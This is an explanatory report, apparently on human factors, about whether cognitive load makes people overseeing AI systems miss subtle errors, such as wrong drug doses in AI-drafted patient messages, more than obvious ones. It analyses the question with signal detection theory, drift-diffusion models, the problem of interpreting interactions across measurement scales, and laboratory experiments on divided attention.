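# Why people overseeing AI under load miss subtle errors more than obvious ones

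## Subtle errors, obvious errors and cognitive load: what the terms mean

In human oversight of AI, a person called an overseer checks what an AI system produces or does and can correct or stop it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor the system and intervene when a risk calls for it. Overseers catch some errors easily and others hardly at all, and this report examines the claim that the gap widens when they are busy, hurried or tired.

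Doctors' replies to patients are a convenient example. Olsen (2026), in *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds*, reports that the number of messages patients wrote to their clinics through online portals rose 153% between 2020 and 2025. Some health systems now have a language model draft the replies, and according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages do little for provider burnout*, most healthcare organisations require a clinician to review each draft before sending it.

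Suppose a family physician has forty such drafts to approve at eight in the evening. One, a reply to Maria Lopez, begins "Dear Mr Thompson". Another tells a patient to take 5 mg of warfarin, a blood thinner, every evening, but the patient's chart lists 2.5 mg. Both are ordinary doses, the sentence around the number is fluent, and no warning appears on the screen. The physician can catch the wrong name by glancing at the top of the message, but has to remember the right dose or open the chart to catch the wrong one.

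The scene is invented, but doctors do work under this kind of pressure. Connecticut Public's *Dartmouth study finds AI can help doctors sound more empathetic* (2026) describes Tim Burdick, a family physician who sees around 15 patients a day, gets roughly 500 messages a week and answers them until 9:30 at night. When Burdick and colleagues had six language models draft replies to real, anonymised messages, the models introduced errors and were too quick to diagnose and treat. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found a near-universal need for clinicians to edit the drafts in pilots at working clinics. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) points out the obvious danger that a clinician will send poor draft content unedited.

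The claim is that cognitive load lowers detection of subtle errors, such as a wrong dose, more than it lowers detection of obvious ones, such as a wrong name. This is narrower than the claim that busy people miss more errors. Suppose an unhurried physician catches 98 of 100 wrong names and 70 of 100 wrong doses. If the same physician catches 95 wrong names and 45 wrong doses at the end of a long day, the claim holds, because detection fell by 3 for names and by 25 for doses. If the physician instead catches 88 wrong names and 60 wrong doses, detection fell by 10 for both and the claim fails, even though the physician still misses more wrong doses than wrong names.

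Even that verdict depends on the measure used. In the second case, missed names rose sixfold, from 2 to 12, while missed doses rose by only a third, from 30 to 40. Anyone who claims that load harms the detection of subtle errors "more" should therefore say which scale they are using.

### What makes an error subtle

Salience is how strongly an error stands out from correct output to someone who is not looking for that particular error. Subtle errors have low salience, while obvious errors have high salience, so an attentive, unhurried overseer nearly always catches the obvious ones.

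The definition specifies an unhurried overseer because if researchers labelled an error subtle when tired people missed it, the claim would be true by definition. They have to determine salience before adding the load, for instance by the contrast of a mark against its background or by how often rested people catch the error. Salience also depends on who is looking. A nurse who manages this patient's warfarin might notice "5 mg" as quickly as anyone would notice a stranger's name.

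"Subtle" covers at least three things. An error can be hard to see, like a small pale nodule on a chest scan. It can be plausible in meaning, like a clearly printed 5 mg dose that is wrong because of a fact recorded elsewhere. Or it can trigger no failure signal, such as an error message or a failed test. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) compared errors with and without a failure signal in an experiment in which 36 people worked with an AI coding agent. On some tasks the agent's code had a plausible defect that passed the automated checks, and on others it had a defect that made the checks fail visibly.

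These properties can vary independently. If the pharmacy software raises an alert, the wrong dose is no longer a silent failure, but the number is as plausible as before. The properties also put different demands on the overseer. Gaube and colleagues list three conditions for successful monitoring: the relevant information has to be available, and the overseer has to detect it and interpret it correctly. Faintness mainly makes detection harder, plausibility mainly makes interpretation harder, and a missing failure signal removes one of the cues that might have been available. The match is loose, since the wrong dose is also a problem of availability if the chart is four clicks away, but it gives some reason to doubt that "subtlety" is one quantity.

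Whether an error is subtle or obvious does not depend on how much harm it does. A subtle error such as a doubled warfarin dose can make a patient bleed, while an obvious one such as a wrong name in the greeting may cause only embarrassment. But a small dosing error may make no clinical difference, and a misdirected letter may disclose somebody's test results. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a 2017 experiment, shows that errors can be serious even when nothing signals them. When software that was supposed to warn participants of prescribing errors failed to do so, they missed 28.7% more errors than people who had no such software. The researchers rated the missed errors from significant to potentially lethal, and most as serious.

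### What counts as load

Cognitive load is demand on attention and on working memory, the small store in which people hold what they are thinking about. Researchers who study overseers under load consider at least four situations. The overseer may have a second task, such as answering the phone between drafts. They may be under time pressure, with a fixed number of seconds for each item. They may have so many items that it takes deliberate effort to treat the five-hundredth message of the week as carefully as the first. Or they may have been watching for a long time while little happened. Gaube and colleagues point out that oversight often involves long stretches of passive monitoring, which people are poorly suited to.

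People who supervise AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own, often face several of these at once. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes users who pursue their own goal while also judging whether each of the agent's steps is accurate and safe. The agent produces plans, reasoning and intermediate results faster than anyone can read them, and it keeps asking for permission to continue. This leads to "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve.

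Checking a tool's output adds to cognitive load, even when the tool is meant to save work. TechTarget reports that clinicians at Columbia University Irving Medical Center replied 29.5% faster when they used drafts from a drafting tool, yet overall response times rose 8.6% after the tool was introduced. This is partly because clinicians must review each draft and perhaps correct it, which the researchers acknowledged adds to the cognitive burden.

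Three kinds of subtlety and four kinds of load make twelve pairings, and a finding about one pairing may not hold for another. Someone who listens to a phone call while reading can still look at the whole page, but may have no working memory left to compare 5 mg with the dose they saw in the chart. A reader under a strict time limit may never reach the relevant line or open the chart. After two hours of watching a quiet screen, a person may have ample memory and time but no longer be paying attention. So an experiment in which volunteers watch for faint flashes over a long session is decent evidence about faint signals and long sessions. Applying its result to a physician with forty fluent drafts and twenty minutes requires a further argument that the same mental resource is running short in both cases. Such an argument is sometimes available, but often nobody has made it.

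Burdick's evenings combine many messages with a working day that began at seven in the morning. Reports from practice therefore seldom show which kind of load caused someone to miss an error, and experiments that vary one kind at a time are needed to find out.

### Oversight as signal detection

When the physician reviews a draft, flagging the wrong warfarin dose is a hit, letting it pass is a miss, and flagging a correct draft is a false alarm. The hit rate is the share of real errors that the overseer flags, and the miss rate is the share the overseer lets pass. The false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the overseer flags. False alarms take time and can also make outputs worse, because human oversight can introduce errors into accurate AI outputs (In-Mind, *Human oversight of AI*).

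We can learn little about how good an overseer is from their hit rate alone. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains why with a memory test, in which people see a series of faces and say whether they have studied each one before. One person says "old" to 84% of the studied faces and 16% of the new ones. Another says "old" to 98% of the studied faces, but also to half of the new ones. The first person gets 84% correct and the second 74%. Signal detection theory treats such judgements as decisions based on noisy evidence, and on its standard assumptions the two have equally good memories but the second is more willing to say "old".

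The theory separates two parts of performance. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well an overseer tells errors from correct output, regardless of how readily they raise an alarm. The criterion is how much evidence they want before calling something an error. A physician who sends back half of all drafts will stop nearly every wrong dose without being better than anyone else at telling wrong doses from right ones. Load might lower sensitivity, making wrong doses harder to distinguish from right ones, or it might leave sensitivity unchanged and make the physician reluctant to flag anything because each flag adds five minutes of work. Presenting the dose more clearly would help in the first case but do little in the second.

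Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue that oversight works only if people reliably detect errors. They propose using signal detection theory to study what affects people's sensitivity to errors and what affects their response bias, meaning their tendency to report an error given the evidence for one. They sort the possible influences into features of the task, the AI system and the person. Load fits naturally among the task features.

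Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give an example of the two quantities changing separately. They had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, some alone and some with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. People who got an AI recommendation needed less evidence to say that the theme was there, but sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups. Participants were looking for a theme rather than for the AI's mistakes, and the experiment did not deliberately add load, so the result is more relevant to the method than to the claim that overseers under load miss subtle errors more than obvious ones.

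Signal detection also requires someone to define what counts as an error. Langer and colleagues include unfair outputs among the errors to detect, and say that someone has to choose a standard for fairness. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, discuss the hiring example from Langer and colleagues. Ten women and ten men apply, and the AI system picks three of the women and four of the men for interview, so the women's selection rate is 75% of the men's. If the provider has set a minimum above 75%, an overseer who approves the list has missed an error. Without a threshold, the overseer has to use discretion, and the decision can't be scored as a hit or a miss. A wrong warfarin dose is easier to classify because it can be checked against the chart. It is harder to say whether a draft that recommends treatment somewhat too eagerly contains an error, and this was one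 of the more common faults in the Dartmouth drafts.

The explanation so far assumes that the overseer is processing the draft, which they stop doing during a lapse. For example, the physician looks over the reply to Maria Lopez while thinking about tomorrow's first appointment, then clicks "send". A lapse lets an obvious error like "Dear Mr Thompson" through as readily as a subtle one like the wrong dose. If load worked only by causing lapses, it would make people miss both kinds of error, so how much of its effect comes from lapses matters a great deal to the claim.

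### Automation bias

People also let errors through because they trust the machine. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes Mosier and colleagues' definition of automation bias, which describes it as the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This means the overseer follows the system's output without checking it enough. The definition covers omission errors, where people miss a problem because the system did not flag it, and commission errors, where they act on wrong advice.

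Not looking for an error differs from looking and failing to see it, although the log records both as misses. One physician might leave the chart closed because the drafts have been right all week, while another compares every dose with the chart but misreads "2.5".

An overseer may also form a sound judgement and then give it up. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, had 48 physicians and final-year medical students classify 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI whose accuracy fell in steps from 90% to zero. Half of the participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice. Those first answers stayed about equally accurate throughout, but their final answers got worse as the AI did, falling to 52% correct in the last block. Only 12.5% of all participants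 mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable. The researchers had also deliberately mismatched sound and image in the last block, so that final drop cannot be attributed entirely to bad advice. Still, poor hearing does not explain why people changed answers they had already given.

Complacency is a related term. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes it as monitoring an automated system less often than one should, with failures as a result. A complacent physician might open only every fifth draft. Complacency is directly linked to load. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a system's errors when the system has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when they are at the end of a shift. If an experiment finds more misses under load, the load may therefore have made the errors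 harder to see, or it may have made people stop looking. To tell the two apart, researchers need a record of what the overseer opened, read or checked.

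## What detection theory predicts when an overseer is loaded

We can use signal detection theory to calculate how lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion and lapses would each change the detection of subtle and obvious errors. The three predictions differ, and one goes against the claim that overseers under load miss subtle errors more than obvious ones.

Suppose every draft gives the physician some amount of evidence that something is wrong with it. Correct drafts give little on average and faulty drafts give more, but both vary, since a correct draft may contain an odd phrase and a faulty one may read smoothly. The physician flags a draft when the evidence exceeds the criterion. In the simplest version of the theory, the evidence from correct drafts and the evidence from faulty ones follow two bell-shaped normal curves of equal width, and d′ is the distance between their peaks in standard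 deviations. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives the formula:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(5%) is about −1.64.

If the physician flags 5% of correct drafts, the criterion is 1.64 standard deviations above the average correct draft. Suppose wrong names have a d′ of 4 and wrong doses a d′ of 2. For names, z(hit rate) is 4 − 1.64 = 2.36, or a hit rate of 99%. For doses, it is 2 − 1.64 = 0.36, or a hit rate of 64%. These values are invented, but they roughly fit an error that an unhurried person nearly always catches and one that the same person catches two times in three.

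Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, define a separate measure for the criterion, its distance from the midpoint between the two curves:

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)] / 2

A positive c means that the overseer leans towards letting drafts pass. The measure is awkward when the drafts contain several kinds of error. This physician has a single criterion, yet c is −0.36 for name errors and 0.64 for dose errors, because c is measured from a different midpoint for each. Measuring the criterion from the average correct draft is simpler, because that gives 1.64 for both.

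### Three ways load can act

If load lowers sensitivity by taking 1 off both d′ values, and false alarms stay at 5%, the physician catches 91% of wrong names and 26% of wrong doses. Detection falls by 8 percentage points for names and 38 for doses because of the shape of the normal curve. Nearly all wrong names give evidence well above the criterion, so when they all become a little less conspicuous, only the few in the tail fall below it. The evidence from wrong doses clusters around the criterion, so the same change pushes a large share of them below it.

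A stricter criterion has a similar effect. If the physician demands half a standard deviation more evidence before flagging anything, hit rates fall to 97% for names and 44% for doses. False alarms fall too, from 5% to 1.6%.

Overseers with a backlog probably adopt a stricter criterion. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a reviewer who uses warning signs in the task and the draft to estimate how likely an error is, then decides whether to check the draft closely. Every minute of checking delays the rest of the queue, so the reviewer checks fewer drafts as the queue grows. This criterion is for checking drafts rather than flagging them, but it works against subtle errors in much the same way, because a fluent draft with a plausible wrong dose has few warning signs and would be among the first that the reviewer stops checking closely. Factory inspectors also tend to detect fewer faulty items as a shift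 goes on, which Stanislaw and Todorov attribute mostly to a change in response bias.

Lapses, by contrast, lower the hit rate for both kinds of error by the same proportion. Suppose the physician is distracted during 20% of drafts and approves all of those. The hit rate falls from 99% to 79% for names and from 64% to 51% for doses. The drop is larger in percentage points for names because their hit rate started higher.

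| What load does | Wrong names caught | Wrong doses caught | False alarms | Points lost (names / doses) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99% | 64% | 5% | – |
| Takes 1 off each d′ | 91% | 26% | 5% | 8 / 38 |
| Makes the criterion 0.5 stricter | 97% | 44% | 1.6% | 2 / 20 |
| Causes lapses on 20% of drafts | 79% | 51% | 4% | 20 / 13 |

Real load probably has several of these effects at once. If it lowers each d′ by 1 and also causes lapses, the lapses have to reach about 46% of drafts before detection falls by more points for name errors than for dose errors. If it makes the criterion 0.5 stricter and also causes lapses, that threshold is about 33%. A modest number of lapses would therefore shrink the difference between subtle and obvious errors without reversing it. But if an overseer approves half the drafts without reading them, load could well reduce detection of obvious errors more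 than subtle ones, contrary to the claim.

Making the criterion a full standard deviation stricter gives the same hit rates as taking 1 off each d′, 91% and 26%. The only difference is in the false alarm rate, which the stricter criterion would lower from 5% to 0.4%. *Beyond detection rate* (2025) points out that in studies of long watches, people often raise so few false alarms from the start that the rate has no room to fall. The physician has the same problem. Among 38 correct drafts in one evening, a 5% rate means about two false alarms and a 0.4% rate most likely means none, so nobody could tell from one evening's log whether d′ had fallen or the criterion had become stricter.

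The distinction between sensitivity and criterion matters because the remedies differ. Stanislaw and Todorov recount that radiologists used to disagree about the same X-rays, and nobody knew why until researchers found that the radiologists' criteria were partly responsible. Radiologists were then told to read every image with a lenient criterion first and to recheck the positive ones with a strict one. That would have helped little if some of them had been unable to see the lesions.

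### The same three effects as one curve

Researchers can separate these effects if they test errors at many levels of salience instead of two. They then plot the share of errors that people flag at each level, which usually gives an S-shaped curve called a psychometric function. Wichmann and Hill (2000), in *The psychometric function I*, write it as:

ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) F(x; α, β)

Here x is the strength of the signal, in this case the salience of the error. F is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and α and β set its position and steepness. The full curve starts at γ, the rate of flagging when there is no signal, and levels off at 1 − λ, so λ is the share of errors that the overseer misses however blatant they are.

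For the unhurried physician, x is the error's d′, F is the cumulative normal curve, γ and λ are both zero, and α is 1.64, the d′ of an error the physician catches half the time. According to Gyles, Yamani and McCarley's *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, the criterion sets the horizontal position of such a curve, sensitivity sets its steepness, lapses set its upper limit, and guesses set its lower limit. A criterion 0.5 stricter therefore moves α from 1.64 to 2.14, and lapses on 20% of drafts raise λ from 0 to 0.2. If the physician flagged some drafts at random during lapses, γ would also rise.

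A loss of sensitivity can be modelled in two ways. Subtracting 1 from every d′ shifts the curve sideways, as a stricter criterion would, but leaves the false alarm rate unchanged. Gyles and colleagues instead use lower sensitivity to mean more random noise in the observer's own processing, which flattens the curve and shrinks every d′ by the same proportion. If load shrinks each d′ by a quarter, it falls from 4 to 3 for names and from 2 to 1.5 for doses. With false alarms still at 5%, the physician then catches 91% of names and 44% of doses. Doses again lose more, dropping 20 points while names drop 8.

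But this result depends on the false alarm rate staying at 5%. Extra noise also makes correct drafts look suspicious. If the physician keeps the same criterion, false alarms rise to 11%, while hit rates fall only to 96% for obvious errors and 60% for subtle ones. Both hit rates then drop by just 3 or 4 points, and most of the harm comes from the physician sending back correct drafts. So the prediction that lower sensitivity hurts detection of subtle errors more assumes that overseers under load don't let their false alarms rise. This is plausible for someone in a hurry, because every flag takes time, but it can be checked only if a study reports false alarms.

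Ignoring lapses causes a different mistake. Wichmann and Hill describe an observer who has nearly finished six blocks of 50 trials in a visual detection task, with a perfect score on the strongest stimulus. On the last trial, the observer blinks, has to guess and gets it wrong. If the analyst assumes there are no lapses, this one trial cuts the estimated slope of the curve from 1.045 to 0.560, as if the observer had much poorer eyesight. If the analyst allows the lapse rate λ to be slightly above zero, the slope stays at about 1.06.

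The d′ formula is misleading in the same way. A physician who lapses on 20% of drafts has a hit rate of 79% for names and a false alarm rate of 4%, which gives a d′ of about 2.6 instead of 4. For doses, the formula gives 1.8 instead of 2. An experimenter would conclude that load had reduced the physician's sensitivity, mainly to obvious errors, even though sensitivity hadn't changed on the drafts the physician read.

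Gyles and colleagues point out that a single hit rate and false alarm rate are not enough to estimate sensitivity, criterion, lapses and guessing together. Very obvious errors help separate these, because most misses of them must be lapses. *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* reports signs of lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion and more lapses, based on whole curves fitted to data from a long visual task.

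It's hard to say what lapse rate to expect from an overseer. Wichmann and Hill cap the lapse rate, λ, at 6% when they fit their curves, and recommend encouraging or replacing any observer who actually lapses more often. Their observers are volunteers in vision experiments, and I would not assume that the same limit holds for a physician at 9:30 at night.

### Errors with little left to lose

The loss grows as errors get subtler, but only up to a point. The unhurried physician catches only 13% of errors with a d′ of 0.5, and flags 5% of correct drafts. At worst, load reduces d′ to zero, where the physician flags faulty drafts as often as correct ones, so the hit rate can fall by only 8 points, to 5%. This is a floor effect. There is also a ceiling effect for very obvious errors, which can lose some d′ and still be far above the criterion.

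| d′ without load | Caught without load | Caught after losing 1 (or all) of d′ | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13% | 5% | 8 |
| 1 | 26% | 5% | 21 |
| 2 | 64% | 26% | 38 |
| 3 | 91% | 64% | 27 |
| 4 | 99% | 91% | 8 |
| 5 | nearly 100% | 99% | 1 |

The hit rate drops most at a d′ of about 2.1, from 69% to 31%. The claim should therefore hold best for errors that a rested overseer catches somewhat more than half the time. An experimenter who compares obvious errors at a d′ of 4 with nearly invisible ones at 0.5 would find that the hit rate falls by 8 points for both, and might wrongly conclude that salience doesn't change the effect of load.

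Averages can hide the effect too. Suppose half of the errors that a researcher labels "subtle" have a d′ of 4 and the other half have a d′ of 0.5. An unhurried overseer catches 56% of them. That average is mid-range, but load lowers it by only 8 points because no single error has a mid-range detection rate. To test the claim properly, researchers need to know how often people catch each error without load, not only the average for the category.

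### What haste does

None of these calculations involves time, so to account for haste we need a model of how a decision unfolds. The usual one is the drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches one of two bounds. Here the upper bound is "this draft has an error" and the lower one is "this draft is fine". The model has some biological support. Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *The Drift Diffusion Model* describes experiments with moving dots in which the activity of eye-movement neurons rose faster when more of the dots moved, and reached the same level just before each decision.

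The model has three quantities. The drift rate v is the average speed at which evidence builds up, and it is higher for salient errors. The noise s is how much the evidence fluctuates. The distance a from the starting point to either bound is how much evidence the person collects before deciding. *Do humans produce the speed-accuracy tradeoff that maximizes reward rate?* (Bogacz, Hu and colleagues, 2010) explains that in this model people trade accuracy for speed mainly by changing the decision threshold. Haste therefore means a smaller a.

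To find the probability that the overseer catches an error, let h(x) be the probability of ending at the upper bound when the evidence so far is x. A moment later the evidence will have moved a little, but the average of h over all the places it might have moved to must equal h(x). This gives the equation

v · dh/dx + (s²/2) · d²h/dx² = 0

with h = 1 at the upper bound and h = 0 at the lower one. The solution is

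h(x) = [1 − exp(−2v(x + a)/s²)] / [1 − exp(−4va/s²)]

and for a person who starts halfway between the bounds, at x = 0, it simplifies to

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−2va/s²))

If the noise s is 1, the evidence strength v is 2 for an obvious error and 0.5 for a subtle one, and the decision threshold a is 1.5, the overseer catches 99.8% of obvious errors and 82% of subtle ones. Halving a to 0.75 reduces these to 95% and 68%, a loss of about 5 points for obvious errors and 14 for subtle ones. An overseer with strong evidence usually reaches the right conclusion even when they stop early, but one with weak evidence needs more time for the noise to average out.

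Haste also saves the most time on drafts with subtle errors, where it does the most harm. With these values, the formula for average response time in *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) implies that halving a cuts the decision time for a subtle error from 1.9 to 0.5 units, but for an obvious one only from 0.7 to 0.3. Haste can still be rational. Bogacz, Brown and colleagues prove in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making* that some trade-off between speed and accuracy always maximises the rate of reward, for instance the number of correct decisions per unit of time. A physician who lowers the bounds to get through forty drafts may be close to that optimum, but it is the wrong one to aim for if one missed dose matters more than thirty prompt replies.

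The model also has a floor of 50%, because someone with no evidence reaches each bound equally often. At v = 0.1, halving the value of *a* lowers detection only from 57% to 54%.

A more serious limitation is the assumption that the evidence favours the truth on average. If the physician never opens the chart, everything visible in the warfarin draft suggests that it is fine, and v is negative. With v = −0.5, the formula gives a hit rate of 18% for the patient overseer and 32% for the hasty one. Haste helps here only because it moves decisions closer to chance. Looking at a plausible error for longer doesn't help without the information that would expose it. When time pressure stops the physician from opening the chart, it changes v itself, which can lower the hit rate much more than the calculation with a smaller a suggests.

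### The objection about scales

Nearly all of these comparisons are in percentage points, and the oldest objection to them is that the results might differ on another scale. Statisticians call it an interaction when the effect of one variable depends on the level of another, as when load reduces detection of subtle errors more than it reduces detection of obvious ones. The psychologist Geoffrey Loftus argued that most interactions are much harder to interpret than they look.

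Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, points out that psychologists use the probability of a correct answer to learn about something they can't observe, such as the quality of the information in a person's memory, but seldom know what curve connects the two. Loftus applied four possible curves to one set of invented results, in which people's scores fell faster in the first condition than in the second. With two of the curves, forgetting was also faster in the first condition. With the third it was equally fast in both, and with the fourth it was slower in the first.

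Wagenmakers and colleagues illustrate the problem with a 100 km drive. Going from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while going from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14, even though both are increases of 10 km/h. The starting speed therefore matters if we care about time, but not if we care about speed.

If load lowers an overseer's d′ by 1 for both names and doses, there is no interaction on the d′ scale. In percentage points, the hit rate falls far more for doses (about 38 points) than for names (about 8). But the miss rate rises about ninefold for names, from 0.9% to 8.8%, and only roughly doubles for doses, from 36% to 74%. Log odds, the logarithm of hits divided by misses, also fall more for names, by 2.3 compared with 1.6 for doses. If load instead reduces each d′ by a quarter, d′ falls twice as much for names as for doses, even though the hit rate falls more for doses.

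An interaction persists under every change of scale only if the lines on the graph cross, as they would if load made people catch fewer wrong doses but more wrong names. The claim about overseers predicts that both hit rates fall and that people still catch more obvious errors than subtle ones, so the lines would not cross. An experiment with two levels of load and two of salience could therefore confirm the claim without showing that load reduces the underlying ability to detect subtle errors more than the ability to detect obvious ones.

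Wagenmakers and colleagues classify a result as borderline if load lowers detection of subtle errors but not of obvious ones, because such a result depends on the effect on obvious errors being exactly zero. A non-significant test doesn't establish that, especially near the ceiling, where small differences are very hard to detect. In the example, the same shift in criterion that lowers detection of dose errors by 20 points lowers detection of obvious errors only from 99% to 97%, a drop that a small experiment would easily miss.

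*Buy three but get only two*, a later paper, generalises Loftus's argument. An experiment with two factors at two levels each yields two main effects and an interaction, and the smallest of the three is always uninterpretable. In the example, salience makes an average difference of 50 points and load 23, while the interaction, calculated the same way, is 15. The interaction, which is the effect the claim is about, is therefore uninterpretable.

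Psychologists have mostly ignored the problem. Wagenmakers and colleagues found 66 significant interactions of this simple type in the 2008 volume of *Psychology and Aging*, and could classify only four as safe from a change of scale. They also gave 100 people, most of them psychology students and professors, an example of an interaction that a change of scale could remove. Only four people recognised that it was removable.

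There are partial remedies. Loftus notes that with at least three levels of each factor, some patterns of results rule out every rescaling even though no lines cross. Wagenmakers and colleagues suggest matching the conditions so that they start from the same score. That would work for comparing two kinds of subtle error, such as a faint nodule and a plausible wrong dose that rested people each catch 64% of the time, but not for comparing obvious errors with subtle ones, which by definition start from different scores.

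They also suggest checking whether a result holds on several plausible scales. For the physician whose hit rate falls from 98% to 95% for names and from 70% to 45% for doses, the drop is larger for doses in percentage points, in d′ (0.65 against 0.41, if false alarms stay constant) and, slightly, in log odds. Only the ratio of misses shows a larger effect for names. This is better evidence of a special weakness in catching subtle errors than the earlier example, where the difference disappeared in d′. The physician who loses 10 percentage points on both loses 0.88 of d′ on names and 0.27 on doses, which is roughly what lapses would produce.

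### Which scale to use

The objection is much stronger against theories about what load does to the mind than against claims about how many errors get through. Wagenmakers and colleagues say explicitly that they do not dispute interactions in the observed data. If a physician under load misses a doubled warfarin dose, the patient is in the same danger whether or not load reduced d′ equally for names and doses.

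Percentage points are the right scale for estimating how many more errors will reach patients, provided they are multiplied by the number of errors of each kind. If a year's drafts contain 100 wrong names and 100 wrong doses, lowering each d′ by 1 lets through about 8 more wrong names and 38 more wrong doses. If there are 1,000 wrong names, it lets through 78 more of them, so obvious errors make up most of the increase, though perhaps not most of the harm.

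The ratio of misses matters to anyone who has relied on a particular miss rate. A hospital might have accepted AI drafting because reviewers missed fewer than one misaddressed letter in a hundred. It needs to know that they now miss almost nine in a hundred, even if wrong doses account for more of the additional misses.

d′ is more useful for choosing a remedy, or for finding out whether subtle errors are vulnerable to load in a way that obvious ones aren't, as long as the overseer isn't lapsing. If d′ falls equally for names and doses, a single cause may be enough to explain both losses, and a hospital might recover much of each by reducing the load. If d′ falls more for doses, load is probably interfering with something that only doses require, such as remembering the number in the chart. Displaying the prescribed dose beside the draft could then help even when the physician is as busy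 as before.

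## Laboratory experiments on divided and sustained attention

People catch obvious errors more often than subtle ones even without load, which makes it hard to compare how load affects each. *Visual search among items of different salience* (Braun, 1994) avoided this problem by making a salient target and a faint one equally hard to find before adding any load. It is one of the most direct laboratory tests of the claim that load makes people miss subtle errors more than obvious ones.

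### A second task

Braun's observers searched a display for either its most salient or its least salient item. The items differed in size, contrast, colour saturation or pattern, so the target might be a large shape among small ones or a small shape among large ones. A mask, a pattern that cuts off further processing of the display, appeared soon afterwards. Braun delayed the mask longer, on average, in searches for the least salient item, which made the two kinds of search about equally difficult.

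The observers then searched while also telling letters apart at the centre of the screen, which kept their attention away from the surrounding search items. They became much worse at finding the least salient item but only moderately worse at finding the most salient one. Macaques with damage to V4, a visual area of the brain, had shown the same pattern in similar searches.

Starting both targets at the same detection rate answers much of the objection about scales. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people find both targets 85% of the time without the letters, but with the letters they find the faint one 60% of the time and the salient one 78%. Because both start at 85% and any sensible scale keeps 60% below 78%, detection of the faint target suffers more whether we measure the change in percentage points, log odds or the ratio of misses.

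This still assumes that the same curve relates ability to score in both searches. Another limitation is that Braun made the salient target harder by giving people less time to see it, so it was no longer obvious even to an unhurried person. The experiment is therefore good evidence that faint targets need more attention than salient ones, but it is less useful for estimating how many more errors of each kind an overseer with a second task would miss.

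*Attentional Requirements on Feature Search Are Modulated by Stimulus Properties* (Ettwig and Bronkhorst, 2013) reports results for obvious targets. Volunteers watched a rapid stream of black letters and named the one white letter in it. A ring of patches flashed up around the stream for 160 milliseconds, either with the white letter or a fraction of a second later, and the volunteers also said whether one patch differed from the rest in motion, colour or orientation. In some experiments the moving or coloured patch was conspicuous. In others, the researchers lowered the contrast or the colour difference until each person was right about 95% of the time when doing the patch task alone.

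| Odd patch | Correct, search alone | Correct, with letter task | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion, conspicuous | 99.4% | 98.0% | 1.4 |
| Motion, faint | 96.0% | 91.4% | 4.6 |
| Colour, conspicuous | 96.5% | 96.0% | 0.5 |
| Colour, faint | 94.9% | 88.4% | 6.5 |
| Orientation | 94.9% | 83.3% | 11.6 |

The letter task lowered accuracy by more percentage points for the faint patches than for the conspicuous ones, for both motion and colour. The colour result also holds on other scales, with wrong answers rising by about a seventh for the conspicuous patch and more than doubling for the faint one. The motion result reverses on those scales. Wrong answers more than tripled for the conspicuous patch, from 0.6% to 2.0%, but about doubled for the faint one, and the log odds of a correct answer also fell more for the conspicuous patch. Ettwig and Bronkhorst warn that scores so close to 100%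 could have hidden some interference.

The comparison calls for caution for other reasons too. Different people took part in each experiment, and the scores combine hits with correct "no" answers, so they don't show whether people missed more patches or raised more false alarms. The experiments with faint patches used three delays between the white letter and the ring, while those with conspicuous patches used four. Since the letter task hurt detection of the faint patches only when the letter and ring appeared together, having one fewer harmless delay inflates the average loss for those patches. Correcting for this would reduce the losses for faint patches to roughly 3.5 and 4.8 points, still more than for the conspicuous ones.

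Detection scores may understate how much a subtle target impairs performance. People named 96.3% of the white letters when the coloured patch was conspicuous but only 80.9% when it was faint. Ettwig and Bronkhorst find this drop hard to explain, but some people seem to have kept up the search by giving less attention to the letters. A physician who checks drafts while on the phone could likewise catch the wrong dose but lose track of the call.

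The orientation result shows that how hard a task is on its own doesn't determine how much a second task will impair it. When people had only the search to do, they did about as well on orientation as on faint colour, but adding the letter task cost them nearly twice as many points on orientation. The interference also lasted longer, for at least 320 milliseconds after the white letter. Ettwig and Bronkhorst suggest that this is because letters are made of lines at different orientations, so both tasks compete for the same processing. By the same reasoning, a physician listening to someone read out test results might find it especially hard to compare doses.

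Findings differ on whether detecting an odd orientation takes attention. In *Withdrawing attention at little or no cost*, Braun and Julesz (1998) found that people doing a similar central task could also detect one oddly oriented element in an array with little or no loss in performance, even when the element was barely discriminable. If subtlety alone made targets easier to miss during a second task, the loss should have grown as the element became harder to see.

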